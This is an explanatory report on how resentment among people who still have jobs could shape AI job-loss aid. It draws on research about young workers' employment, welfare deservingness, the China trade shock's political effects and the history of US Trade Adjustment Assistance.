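# Resentment Among People Still in Work and the Politics of AI Transition Policy

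## Why the views of people still in work matter

AI transition policy is the set of government measures meant to help workers and places cope with job or wage losses caused by artificial intelligence (AI). It includes cash benefits, retraining and temporary top-ups for people who have to take lower-paid jobs. Governments faced similar problems when mines closed, factory orders went abroad and machines took over assembly lines. Most of the debate concerns displaced workers, who lost their jobs because an employer automated the work, replaced it with imports or shut it down, rather than because of their conduct.

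Voters and legislators decide what aid displaced workers get, and short of mass unemployment, most voters of working age will still have a job. Whether or not their own jobs are at risk, these voters pay for much of the aid and see who receives it. If enough of them think the aid is unfair, even a well-designed programme can fail.

### What the job figures showed by late 2026

The best-known US figures come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used the payroll company ADP's records for a fixed set of firms that together employ 3.5 to 5 million people a month. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew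 by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people in the exposed jobs at the start, there were about 89 at the end, which is 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if employment had kept pace with the other groups.

Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment in the whole sample rose by about 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, so the data show no sign of economy-wide displacement. The gap among young workers opened mainly because firms hired fewer of them; a rise in dismissals contributed much less. The gap is also widening, as the same measure put it at 15% in data up to July 2025.

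Researchers dispute how much of this AI caused. Iscenko and Millet (2026), writing about the 2025 version of the paper, accepted that young workers in these fields were struggling but called the AI diagnosis flawed. One rival explanation is the steep rise in interest rates in 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reasonably reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. They have weaker answers to some other doubts that they raise themselves. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, some of the divergence between occupations began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP records. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the revised paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add that their estimates have become more sensitive to modelling choices once they allow for each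 firm's overall hiring. They describe their results as descriptive patterns, not estimates of AI's effect.

SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, points to other researchers who also found falls in the hiring of young, exposed workers in the US and the UK. For France, *Generative AI*, a post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026, compares hiring on permanent contracts across occupations. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that since November 2022, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 have fallen by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed. The gap narrows with age. French employers also ended fewer contracts, and firms that reported intensive AI use did not differ significantly from other firms in total employment.

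The evidence from Canada is mixed. Its statistics office found little evidence that AI explains the fall in youth hiring there, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. An earlier study from the same office, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew in the three years after ChatGPT's release, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. Economists at the Bank of Canada, however, found that unemployment risk had risen in highly exposed occupations. The cause was again greater difficulty getting hired, with no relative rise in layoffs or resignations. But they measured the rise from 2019, before ChatGPT's release, so generative AI may not account for all of it.

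In *AI and the US labour market*, an article for the European Central Bank, Moder and Pommer (2026) interpret the US evidence as showing muted effects on total employment so far and growing evidence of harm to particular groups. This pattern probably holds in all three countries.

A graduate who never gets a first job is not a displaced worker in the usual sense, because she has not lost a job. She normally cannot claim US unemployment insurance, which requires recent earnings, and there is no event like a factory closure for the news to cover. Even when people do lose jobs, the cause can be unclear. DG Trésor, the French Treasury, warns that firms sometimes use AI as a cover for redundancies they are making for other reasons. If a government reserved aid for people displaced by AI, officials would have to tell the two kinds of redundancy apart, and people who lost work for other reasons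 would have grounds to complain about where officials drew the line.

### The arithmetic of losing 5% of jobs

Nobody has yet observed AI displacing 5% of a national workforce. If it did, the shock would be severe, about as large as the rise in the US unemployment rate during the recession of 2007 to 2009, but 95% of workers would still have their jobs.

If 5% of the US labour force of about 170 million were displaced, 8.5 million people would be out of work. Even if all of them were eligible to vote, they would make up roughly 3.5% of the 245 million or so eligible voters. The popular vote margin in the 2024 presidential election was about 1.5 points, so a group that size could swing a close race if its members voted the same way. But people out of work tend to vote less than people in work, and displaced workers could not pass a programme without the support of a large number of people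 who had not been displaced.

Taxes work in a similar way. Income and payroll taxes have supplied more than four-fifths of US federal revenue in recent years, and most of that comes from people with jobs. Let *u* be the share of the workforce that is displaced and *r* the replacement rate, meaning the benefits a person receives while out of work divided by their previous wage. Suppose that everyone earned the same wage, that the displaced stayed out of work all year, and that a tax on the remaining wages paid for everything. The tax rate would then have to be

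*t* = *u* × *r* / (1 − *u*)

| Share displaced | Replacement rate | Tax on remaining wages | Yearly cost to someone earning $60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 2.6% | about $1,580 |
| 5% | 80% | 4.2% | about $2,530 |
| 10% | 50% | 5.6% | about $3,330 |
| 20% | 50% | 12.5% | $7,500 |

These numbers are crude. Borrowing, company taxes and taxes on retirees would cover part of the real bill, and many displaced workers would find new jobs within the year. On the other hand, the formula leaves out the taxes that displaced workers no longer pay. It does show that the tax rate rises faster than job losses, because each newly displaced worker goes from contributing to claiming. Going from 5% to 20% displaced multiplies job losses by four and the tax rate by almost five.

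The 95% have different stakes in aid. Some are married to a displaced worker. Some expect to be displaced next, and for them the $1,580 is more like an insurance premium than a gift. Others feel safe, or earn little more than the benefit pays, and may see the $1,580 only as a cost. Much of the politics of aid depends on how many people are in each group, which cannot be worked out from job figures alone.

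### Resentment and its targets

Resentment is anger at a perceived unfairness, the belief that someone has got what they did not deserve or has done harm and got away with it. This belief separates resentment from similar feelings such as envy and fear. A person can envy a colleague's pay rise while admitting that the colleague earned it, and can fear losing a job without blaming anybody. Resentment requires someone to blame, and in a wave of job losses there are three main candidates.

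The most obvious target of this resentment is the people who receive aid. A delivery driver who starts at six in the morning may resent a neighbour who gets nearly as much money for staying at home. This anger feeds demands to cut benefits or attach conditions to them, such as workfare rules that penalise unemployed people who refuse jobs or training.

People can also be angry at those they hold responsible, such as the firm that replaced its staff, the company that sold it the AI system, or the politicians who allowed or encouraged the change. A driver who is angry at them may well want the neighbour to receive more, with the firm paying for it.

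People can also direct their anger at third parties who neither received the aid nor made the decision. Immigrants are the usual example. Concern about money alone doesn't easily explain this, but part of the resentment may come from status threat (the fear of losing one's standing in society) or last-place aversion (the dislike of ending up at the bottom).

One person can hold all three at once. Distinguishing them matters because most research on attitudes to welfare measures only feelings towards recipients. A survey that finds wide sympathy for displaced workers is good news for an aid programme, but it provides very little evidence about whether the same respondents want to tax AI firms or close the border.

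### How people judge who merits help

The research on recipients starts from deservingness, the public's judgement of how far a group merits help, as distinct from how much it needs help. In a 1995 survey in the Netherlands, the Dutch sociologist Wim van Oorschot, who did much to establish the field, asked people how far 29 groups should have a right to financial support from society. In later work across Europe, van Oorschot found a stable ranking: the public saw the elderly as most deserving, then sick and disabled people, then the unemployed, with immigrants last. Displaced workers therefore start among the unemployed, whom the public ranks fairly low.

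As Diessner, Durazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare State Deservingness in the Era of Mass Higher Education*, set them out, people use five criteria when they judge a recipient:

- **Control.** The less responsibility people think recipients bear for their situation, the more deserving they seem.
- **Attitude.** Grateful and compliant recipients seem more deserving.
- **Reciprocity.** It helps to have contributed in the past, for instance through a long working life, or to look likely to contribute later.
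- **Identity.** People favour those they see as belonging to their own group.
- **Need.** Greater financial or health needs count in a recipient's favour.

In *Social Welfare as Small-Scale Help* (2012), the Danish political scientist Michael Bang Petersen argued that people sort welfare recipients into two categories, the unlucky and the lazy. On this view, the habit evolved in small groups, where people benefited from helping a neighbour who had met with bad luck and would return the favour, and from refusing one who would only take. People feel compassion for recipients who seem unlucky and anger at those who seem lazy. Petersen calls this judgement a heuristic because it is quick and needs little information.

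In *Crowding Out Culture* (2014), Aarøe and Petersen asked Danes and Americans about a man on welfare. When respondents knew nothing else about him, the Danes were more supportive, as their country's larger welfare state would suggest. The researchers told other respondents either that the man was healthy but didn't want to work, or that he had always worked until an injury stopped him. With either description, the difference between the two countries almost disappeared. Respondents were judging one man, and support for a tax-funded programme with millions of claimants may not follow the same pattern. Still, the result suggests that a few vivid stories about claimants could shape opinion more than a country's traditions do.

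The two accounts overlap, since "unlucky or lazy" roughly combines control and attitude, but they differ on how much other considerations matter. If Petersen is right, people will overlook that a displaced worker is well-off or unfamiliar as long as the bad luck is plain. On the five-criteria view, bad luck is one consideration among several, and the others can outweigh it.

### One displaced office worker

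Imagine a 31-year-old with a university degree who handled claims at an insurance company for seven years and earned $68,000. The company moved the work to an AI system and dismissed the whole team. Her partner still has a job. Four months later she turned down a call-centre job that paid $41,000, and she has told friends that the government's retraining course is a waste of time.

She starts strongly on control, because she did nothing to cause the dismissal. Refusing the job then weakens her case, because from month four onwards an observer can say that she is out of work by choice. She does badly on attitude. Reciprocity is mostly in her favour because she paid taxes on a good salary for seven years, though a colleague of 58 would have a better claim. Identity depends on who is judging. Another office worker would see her as one of their own, but the delivery driver next door may see her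 as someone who always had it easier.

A university degree counts against unemployed people when others judge how much they need help. Diessner and colleagues showed 3,916 Americans pairs of profiles of recently unemployed people and asked which person in each pair should get more income assistance from the government. The profiles varied at random in age, gender, parental background and education, but everyone had worked full-time on the same income. Having a university education made a person 10 percentage points less likely to be chosen. The effect was larger among respondents who believed that graduates find new work more easily, and when the researchers first told respondents how computers and the internet had favoured graduates in the job market.

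A forced choice of this kind shows whom people would help first, not whether they would refuse to help the graduate at all. The survey also dates from October 2024 and described a technology that had benefited graduates, whereas AI may not. If people come to believe that a degree no longer protects anyone, the penalty could shrink, but beliefs about who is privileged may well lag behind the job market by years.

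Her salary is the most awkward fact in her case. She paid more tax, which strengthens her claim on reciprocity, but she probably has savings, which weakens it on need. A benefit set at 80% of her old wage would respect what she paid in, but it would give her $54,400 a year, more than many of the people paying for it earn. A flat benefit would avoid that complaint but leave her unable to pay her mortgage. No benefit formula satisfies both reciprocity and need. By Petersen's quick judgement, she is plainly unlucky on the day she is dismissed, but refusing a job could make her seem lazy overnight. Researchers have since run experiments on whether losing a job to a machine helps a claimant's case.

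### Three outcomes to follow

Resentment matters for policy through what it changes, and three outcomes deserve separate attention.

One view that matters is whether people still in work support benefits for displaced workers, how generous they think those benefits should be, and what conditions they would attach. Support can be high when a programme starts and fall once claimants become visible, so its course over time matters as much as its initial level.

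Job fears are only one source of support for AI regulation, including limits on replacing staff, taxes on automation and rules for the companies that develop AI. People also want AI regulated because of privacy, safety or its effects on children, so a poll that finds a majority for stricter rules does not show that resentment over jobs caused that support.

The last is political stability, which is the hardest to measure. Indicators include whether governments complete their terms, whether parties that reject the existing system gain votes, and whether people strike, riot or turn to violence.

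Resentment can affect support for aid, support for regulation, and who governs in different ways, depending on its target. Anger at recipients most directly affects support for aid. Anger at firms could raise support for regulation while leaving support for aid unchanged, or even increasing it. Anger at third parties might change neither but still determine who governs.

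## Import competition from China and the places that lost factories

Between 1991 and 2007, yearly US imports from China rose from $26 billion to $330 billion in constant prices. Chinese factories had become far more productive as the country moved towards a market economy, and in 2001 China joined the World Trade Organization. US towns that made furniture, clothing, shoes or toys lost work quickly, while many other towns were barely affected. Economists call this the China shock. Because its effects were so uneven, researchers can compare how different areas voted afterwards and study whether people who kept their jobs reacted too.

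### Measuring exposure place by place

Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, groups of counties that share a local job market. They then worked out how much of the rise in Chinese imports competed with each zone's workers:

*exposure* = the sum, over all industries, of (the zone's share of the industry's US jobs × the rise in US imports from China in that industry) ÷ all jobs in the zone

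Suppose a zone has 100,000 workers and 5,000 of them make furniture. If the country has 500,000 furniture workers and furniture imports from China rise by $10 billion, the zone's share of the rise is 1%, or $100 million. That is $1,000 per worker in the zone. The researchers make the same calculation for every other industry and add up the results.

Heavily and lightly exposed zones also differed by roughly $1,000 per worker between 2000 and 2007. Here and below, a "heavily exposed" zone is more exposed than three-quarters of zones, and a "lightly exposed" zone is more exposed than only a quarter.

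Rising US demand can hide the harm from import competition, because when Americans buy more furniture, imports and US furniture jobs can both rise. To avoid this problem, Autor and colleagues predicted each zone's exposure from Chinese sales to eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, and from the zone's mix of jobs ten years earlier. If sales of Chinese toys also rose in Japan and Denmark, the likely reason was a change in China rather than in American tastes. Without this correction, the estimated effect on factory jobs is less than a third as large.

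The method would give misleading results if something common to all rich countries, such as automation, had weakened the same industries and let Chinese goods in. The researchers could not rule this out, but they found that the zones later hit by imports had not been losing factory jobs unusually fast in the 1970s and 1980s.

### Jobs, wages and benefits

Between 2000 and 2007, a zone heavily exposed to Chinese imports lost 4.5% more of its manufacturing jobs than a lightly exposed one, and the share of its working-age adults in work fell by 0.8 percentage points more. Few people seem to have moved away. Most of the drop in employment came from people who stopped looking for work. The drop was nearly three times as large among adults with no education beyond high school as among those who had been to college.

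People who kept their jobs also lost income. Outside manufacturing, weekly pay fell by about 0.8% for each extra $1,000 of exposure, as former factory workers competed for jobs in shops, warehouses and construction while local customers had less to spend. Average factory pay did not fall measurably, perhaps because the most productive workers stayed. Each $1,000 of exposure reduced the average working-age adult's earnings by an estimated $487 a year. About $156 of that, almost a third, came from lower pay among people still in work.

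Government benefits made up for little of this. They rose by about $58 per resident for each $1,000 of exposure, and only 23 cents of that came from Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal programme for people who lose jobs to imports. Disability insurance accounted for about $8, and roughly one in ten of those who lost work ended up on it. Most of this money therefore came through programmes for people who are ill, old or poor, whether or not they had lost a job to imports. Neighbours who saw someone start to claim disability benefits may never have connected the claim to the factory closure, though Autor and colleagues did not study this.

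The researchers estimate that rising competition from China eliminated about 1.5 million manufacturing jobs nationally between 1990 and 2007. That is between a fifth and a quarter of the total fall in manufacturing employment over the period, and less than 1% of the working-age population.

*On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that the surge in imports from China levelled off around 2010, but that the areas exposed to it still had lower employment rates and lower income per person in 2019. According to Brookings' *On the persistence of the China shock*, the researchers estimated that the overall benefits to the US economy, such as cheaper goods, were positive but small. Bertrand (2021), commenting on the paper, questioned how much of the national decline in manufacturing the shock could explain, but accepted that it may have done lasting damage to some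 communities.

*Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), which uses records that follow individual workers, found that the number of jobs in places exposed to Chinese imports more than recovered after 2010. Former factory workers hardly benefited. Most stayed where they were and never regained their old earnings, while the new jobs went mainly to young adults and immigrants in their first US job. This could feed anger at immigrants, but the records contain no information about attitudes.

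### Votes in the United States

*Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) applied the same approach to politics. The table shows how much more each outcome changed in a heavily exposed place than in a lightly exposed one.

| Outcome | Period | Extra change in the heavily exposed place |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News share of the cable news audience | 2004–2012 | +5.2 points |
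| Campaign donations from the most left-wing third of donors | 2002–2010 | +35% |
| Campaign donations from the most right-wing third of donors | 2002–2010 | +23% |
| Turnout among registered voters | 2002–2010 | +2.6 points |
| Chance that a Republican won the House seat | 2002–2010 | +11.8 points |
| Chance that a conservative Republican won the House seat | 2002–2016 | +13 points |
| Republican share of the presidential vote | 2000–2008 | +0.9 points |
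| Republican share of the presidential vote | 2000–2016 | +1.0 points |

The effects on who won House seats look much larger than the effects on presidential votes because a small shift in votes can flip a close district. Republicans did not clearly gain House votes overall. They seem to have gained in competitive districts and lost ground in safe ones, though these estimates are imprecise. Both presidential estimates are only borderline statistically significant.

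The shift favored conservative Republicans in majority-white counties and liberal Democrats in counties where white residents were a minority, while moderate Democrats lost ground in both. Autor and colleagues warn that splitting the data this way raises the risk of chance findings. They offer two explanations. One is that when tax revenue falls and more people need benefits, groups compete harder for public money and back the politicians they see as their own. The other is that economic loss makes people identify more with their ethnic or national group and less with their class, which could lead them to favor trade barriers more and redistribution less. If the second explanation is right, a wave of job losses could reduce demand for aid in the places that need it most.

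Che and colleagues (2016), however, found that Democrats gained votes in congressional elections in counties with more exposure to Chinese imports between 2002 and 2010. Voters may partly have been punishing the party of George W. Bush, who was president for most of that period. Feigenbaum and Hall (2015) found that members of Congress from exposed districts became more likely to vote for protectionist bills but otherwise voted much as before. Import competition seems to have raised demand for protection more consistently than support for either party.

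### Western Europe

In Europe, the shift favoured the radical right. Colantone and Stanig (2017), in *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism*, studied 76 national elections in 15 Western European countries between 1988 and 2007. They calculated exposure for 198 regions in much the same way, and used Chinese sales to the United States to isolate the part of the rise in imports that came from changes in China. Exposure raised the radical right's vote share by about 0.7 percentage points more in a heavily exposed region than in a lightly exposed one. That is a meaningful gain for parties that averaged only 5% of the vote, but it cannot account for most of their support. Exposed regions also shifted towards nationalist and right-wing parties more generally.

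After the Second World War, many Western governments offered voters a bargain in which voters accepted open trade and the state protected them from the losses it caused. Colantone and Stanig argue that voters stopped believing in it. As it became easier for companies to move money abroad, it became harder for governments to tax them to pay for compensation, and politicians could always promise help and withdraw it later. People who lost from trade therefore had less reason to vote for parties that promised generous benefits, though economists might have expected them to. Radical-right parties instead offered what Colantone and Stanig call economic nationalism, which combines trade barriers and national pride with lower taxes and a smaller state at home.

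This account matters for AI transition policy because it suggests that people may reject aid they doubt will arrive or last, even if they don't resent the recipients. But votes can't confirm the account, because someone who votes for a party that opposes trade, immigration and taxes may care about only one of the three.

### Why displaced workers alone cannot account for the shift

A rough calculation suggests that displaced workers in the United States were too few to account for the Republican gains in places exposed to Chinese imports. The share of adults in work fell by 0.8 points more in heavily exposed zones than in less exposed ones between 2000 and 2007, and the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.9 points more between 2000 and 2008. Even if all the extra people out of work had switched from the Democrats to the Republicans, the vote would have moved by less than 0.8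 points, because retired people vote too. The actual effect would have been smaller, since some of those out of work were already Republicans and many did not vote.

The comparison is loose because the two studies measure exposure slightly differently and the vote estimate is uncertain. The fall in employment is also smaller than the number of people who lost work at some point, since many displaced workers found other, worse-paid jobs. Still, displaced workers could have produced the whole shift only if an implausibly large share of them had reacted the same way.

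Survey data from Europe provide more direct evidence. Colantone and Stanig matched about 60,000 survey responses to the import shock in each voter's region. People in exposed regions were more likely to vote for the radical right, and the effect did not differ significantly for service workers, public employees or pensioners, whose jobs or incomes Chinese factories did not threaten directly. The estimate for unemployed people was larger, but too imprecise to show whether they reacted more strongly. On a broader left-right scale, unemployed people moved further to the right than others, and public employees moved less.

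Hays, Lim and Spoon describe the same puzzle, in which people who lose from globalisation are no more likely than anyone else to support right-wing populism, but exposed regions are. Political scientists call this kind of voting sociotropic, meaning that people respond to how their community or country is doing as well as to their own finances. Part of the reaction may still be self-interest, since pay outside the factories fell too and a shop owner has good reason to worry when the local plant closes. Researchers cannot easily separate concern for the town from fear for one's own job, and many people probably feel both.

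### Local decline and the wish for order

Ballard-Rosa, Jensen and Scheve (2018), in *Economic Decline, Social Identity, and Authoritarian Values in the United States*, asked why the reaction went beyond trade policy. They start from the idea that a good job gives people a recognised place in their family and community as well as an income. In their account, when an area declines, members of the historically dominant group feel that they have lost standing. To regain some of it, they demand that everyone else follow the group's norms and support stricter punishment for people who don't. The researchers expect this reaction to be stronger where the minority population is larger. This is a version of status threat in which the local economy is one of the causes.

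The researchers tested the idea with a 2017 national survey that measured authoritarian values, meaning a preference for order and sameness, backed by force if necessary. In relatively diverse areas, people in job markets hit harder by Chinese imports scored higher on these values. A very large difference in exposure (two standard deviations) was associated with a rise of about two-thirds of a standard deviation in authoritarian values and a 25-percentage-point higher chance of voting for Donald Trump in 2016. The effect was much smaller in less diverse areas.

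Ballard-Rosa, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *The economic origins of authoritarian values*, also found more authoritarian values in British regions where Chinese imports hit harder. Each study surveyed people only once, so neither could measure how anyone's values changed as the factories closed. In the US model, a group can also lose standing for reasons unrelated to the economy, so authoritarian values in a declining town do not by themselves prove that the decline caused them.

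### Resentment as people describe it

Election results show where votes moved but little about how voters explained their choices to themselves. Two American researchers spent years listening to people who felt overlooked, and an economic geographer based in Europe made a similar argument about whole regions.

In 2007, the political scientist Katherine Cramer began visiting groups of regulars in cafés, petrol stations and other meeting places across Wisconsin. *The Politics of Resentment* (2016) describes the "rural consciousness" she found there. Rural people believed that decision-makers in the cities ignored them, that the cities took more than their share of public money, and that city people did not respect their way of life. Much of their anger fell on public employees, including local teachers, whose secure jobs and good pensions they felt they were paying for. These people were in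 work, and their resentment concerned who got public money and whether the recipients worked hard enough to deserve it.

The sociologist Arlie Russell Hochschild interviewed conservatives in Louisiana for *Strangers in Their Own Land* (2016) and summed up their outlook as a "deep story". You are waiting patiently in a long line that leads up a hill to the American Dream, and the line has stopped moving. Then you see Black Americans, women, immigrants, refugees and public-sector workers cutting in ahead of you. The president, who should be keeping order, seems to be helping them. In this story, people are angry at those cutting in and at the politicians who let them, while the companies that might have slowed the line barely appear.

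In *The revenge of the places that don't matter* (2018), Andrés Rodríguez-Pose, an economic geographer at the London School of Economics, draws on regional data and election results. He argues that people in declining regions took revenge at the ballot box after hearing for years that the future lay in big cities and that their own towns had none. He sees the divide as more between places than between rich and poor people, and argues that benefits for individuals will not resolve it without better policies for developing declining places.

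Long interviews can show how people connect things that a survey asks about separately, such as pensions, city life and respect. They cannot show how common a view is, because the researchers chose whom to talk to, and they are weak evidence about causes. Hochschild wrote the deep story and then read it to the people interviewed, who recognised themselves in it. Their recognition is some evidence for the story, but people may also agree with a flattering account from a sympathetic listener. Import competition was also not necessary for these feelings. New Orleans, Louisiana's largest city, was among the large commuting zones least exposed to Chinese imports, and rural Wisconsin's distrust of Madison is probably much older than the China shock.

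### The case that immigration, race and party explain more

Many political scientists think economic explanations of populist support miss its main cause. Equitable Growth's *Research-based perspectives on the connection between economic policy and rising support* summarises an essay in which Yotam Margalit argues that support for authoritarian populists comes mainly from "anxiety about cultural and demographic shifts". Diana Mutz (2018) followed the same American voters from 2012 to 2016 and found that those whose finances had worsened were no more likely than others to move towards Trump, but those who felt their group was losing its dominant position were more likely to. Party loyalty explains more of Trump's vote than either finances or group status, since roughly nine in ten Republicans voted for him.

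Margalit argued in an earlier article that a cause can be large enough to decide an election and still explain only a small part of a movement's support. Import competition fits this description. Autor and colleagues calculated that if the China shock had been half as large, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin, Pennsylvania and the presidency in 2016. They call this scenario restrictive because it changes nothing else about the election. Even if the estimate is right, the shift was only about a point, in an election in which Trump won about 46% of the vote.

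Defenders of the economic account reply that culture and economics are not separate causes. If a factory closure makes people more hostile to immigrants, then a study that compares people with equal hostility will hide part of the closure's effect. Colantone and Stanig (2018), in *The Economic Determinants of the "Cultural Backlash"*, make this argument for Europe by linking import exposure to these attitudes. When they allow regions with more foreign-born residents to follow a different trend, the estimated effect of import exposure on the radical-right vote falls by about a sixth but remains statistically significant. Stephen Morgan (2018) disputed Mutz's conclusion after re-analysing the same data, which he argued could not separate status threat from material interests.

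The reply explains changes in support within a region over time better than it explains the level of support. Import competition probably moved some voters, in some cases by activating views they already held on immigration or race. It does not explain why they held those views, or why populists did well in places that had lost few factories. Equitable Growth's *Populist voters feel a sense of loss that is reshaping democracies* makes the related point that many people who feel they have lost political or social standing face no particular hardship.

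### If AI hits cities and graduates

The China shock hit places where a few industries employed many people, most of whom had no degree and did not move away. If AI mainly replaces office work, many of the job losses will instead be in large cities with thousands of employers. Losing 5,000 jobs would cut employment by a tenth in a town with 50,000 workers, but by less than 0.2% in a city region with three million. Graduates also move more readily, and in the China shock employment fell less than half as much among people who had been to college as among those who had not. Office workers who lose their jobs in a big city may feel that their careers have failed, but not that their city is in decline.

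The effects of AI job losses could still spread. Factory closures cut pay in the rest of the local economy, and well-paid office workers support many jobs in restaurants, childcare and cleaning. The China shock measurably changed votes while removing less than 1% of working-age adults from manufacturing, so AI could matter politically even if it displaced less than 5% of the workforce. The nearest equivalent to a factory town would be a small city that depends on a call centre, an insurer or a back office.

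Evidence from the China shock gives little guidance on whether city voters would move left or right. Exposed counties with non-white majorities elected more liberal Democrats, but Ballard-Rosa and colleagues found the strongest shift towards authoritarian values and Trump in relatively diverse areas. We can't infer from either result how graduates react when they are the ones losing out. They might blame employers and AI companies, which are nearer than Chinese factories and much easier for a government to tax.

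Voters outside the cities would also have a say, and the people Cramer listened to already believed that city professionals had easier jobs and took too much public money. A benefit that replaced most of a displaced analyst's salary would send more public money to the cities.

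## Trade Adjustment Assistance in the United States, 1962 to 2022

Decades before the China shock, Congress set up Trade Adjustment Assistance, which gave workers who lost their jobs to imports free training and longer income support than other unemployed people received. It was targeted aid, reserved for people who lost work for a named cause. Jacob Leibenluft, a former White House budget official, notes in Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) that members of Congress and AI companies now point to the program as a model for responding to AI job losses, often without much thought about what went wrong with it.

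President John F. Kennedy proposed the programme in 1962 alongside a bill to cut tariffs. He argued that people hurt by foreign competition should not bear the full burden of a national policy. George Meany, president of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, told senators that the aid was "indispensable to our support of the trade program as a whole". Supporters also hoped it would head off demands for new tariffs. According to *Trade Adjustment Assistance Under the U.S. Trade Act of 1974* (1980), one of the programme's goals was to "bleed political pressure for protectionism". Much of that pressure came from people who still had jobs and feared losing them.

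### From petition to payment

An unemployed worker could not simply claim the aid. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, describes the procedure as it worked from the early 2000s:

1. Within a year of the layoffs, three or more workers, their employer, their union or a state career centre sent a petition to the US Department of Labor.
2. A supervisor in Washington gave the petition to one investigator, who could force the company to hand over confidential records.
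3. The investigator decided whether the plant had lost sales to imports, had moved production abroad, or had supplied or bought from a firm to which one of these things had happened.
4. Approval covered everyone who lost a job at that plant between a date up to one year before the petition and two years after the decision, whoever had filed.
5. Each worker then claimed through a state agency, and had to enrol in training to keep the payments coming.

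Between 1974 and 2016, petitions covered about 8.2 million workers, and investigators approved roughly 63% of them. From 2001, the typical recipient got about $15,000 a year in extended unemployment benefits and $7,500 a year towards training, for up to three years.

Most people covered by an approved petition never collected this money. In 2001 the department approved petitions covering 213,609 workers, of whom 33,800 received benefit cheques and 31,400 entered training, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Standoff Over Workers' Aid May Hinder Trade Measures*. Some found new jobs before their ordinary benefits ran out, and others probably never heard that they qualified.

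### Six years without an approval, then 685,000 in one

In the programme's first six years, workers and unions filed 26 petitions, and the Tariff Commission, which then made the decisions, rejected all of them. The law required proof that imports had risen mainly because of tariff cuts and that those imports were the major cause of the job losses. Officials approved the first petitions in November 1969, after the commission began to read the law less strictly.

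Congress loosened the eligibility test in 1974. Imports only had to have "contributed importantly" to the job losses, and applicants no longer had to show that the imports resulted from a tariff cut. The new law also moved decisions to the Labor Department and raised payments, so that a recipient could get up to 80% of their old wage, including ordinary unemployment benefits.

When car sales collapsed in 1980, investigators approved almost 685,000 workers for assistance, about 592,000 of them from the car industry, and spending that year reached $1.6 billion. *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (1987), a review by the Office of Technology Assessment for Congress, found that the first payment typically arrived 14 to 16 months after the layoff, by which time between half and 70% of recipients were back at work. Much of the money therefore reached people as a lump sum after they had found work again.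 Two-thirds of recipients eventually returned to their old jobs, and only 4% of the workers approved between 1975 and 1981 entered training.

These findings made the programme an easy target when Ronald Reagan became president in 1981. Congress cut the payments to the level of ordinary unemployment benefits and delayed them until those benefits had run out. Approvals also fell sharply, although the legal test had not changed.

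| Fiscal year | Share approved | Workers approved (thousands) | Workers applying (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 65% | 140 | 215 |
| 1980 | 81% | 685 | 841 |
| 1981 | 14% | 51 | 355 |
| 1982 | 12% | 19 | 158 |
| 1986 | 55% | 93 | 168 |

The Labor Department said that many petitions in 1981 came from car dealers and parts makers that did not qualify. But the Office of Technology Assessment found that dealerships accounted for only about 700 applicants that year, and that officials had turned down car assembly plants as often as parts makers. Congress's auditors also found that officials were rejecting borderline cases they would previously have approved, so a worker's eligibility depended partly on who was running the department.

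Later presidents and Congresses widened the programme whenever they wanted votes for trade deals. In 1993 they added workers whose plants moved to Mexico or Canada, and in 2002 they added help with health insurance. The biggest expansion since the 1970s, passed in 2009 during the Great Recession, admitted service workers for the first time, extended income support to as much as two and a half years for people in training, and increased help for workers over 50 who took lower-paid jobs. Investigators approved about 280,000 workers in fiscal year 2010. Congress then trimmed the expansion, renewed the programme in 2015 and let it lapse in 2022. The second Trump administration has proposed closing the programme, which now serves only workers approved before the lapse.

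The programme never came close to the scale of the China shock. From 2004 to 2006, when Chinese imports were rising fast, it covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training.

### Two neighbours

Suppose two neighbors, Ruth and Dana, both operate sewing machines. Ruth loses her job because her factory's customers switch to imported shirts, and Dana loses hers because her factory buys machines that sew by themselves. Both get ordinary unemployment benefits, usually for 26 weeks. After that, Ruth can get income support and have her course fees paid while she retrains. Dana can apply to the general scheme for displaced workers that Congress created in 1982, which has offered less support for training and no comparable extension of benefits.

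The five deservingness criteria don't distinguish between the two women. Neither caused her job loss, both paid taxes, and their needs are the same. The usual defence of treating Ruth better is therefore that the government owes her something. *Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) and Its Role in U.S. Trade Policy* (Hornbeck and Rover, 2011) describes this as an obligation to help the "losers" of a policy the government chose. Similarly, a state that knocks down a house to build a road pays the owner, even if a neighbour whose house burns down has to rely on insurance.

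This is a reasonable principle, but it works only if a government decision caused the loss. The 1962 law required proof of that, and for six years nobody could provide it. Once Congress dropped the requirement, Ruth could qualify even if tariffs had not changed and a foreign factory had simply become better at making shirts. This extended the programme to more people but greatly weakened its reason for excluding Dana. Governments also encourage automation, for instance by funding research.

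Workers on Ruth's side of the boundary were also treated unevenly. Hyman found that some investigators approved far more petitions than others did within the same industry, so two groups of garment workers with equally good cases could get different decisions.

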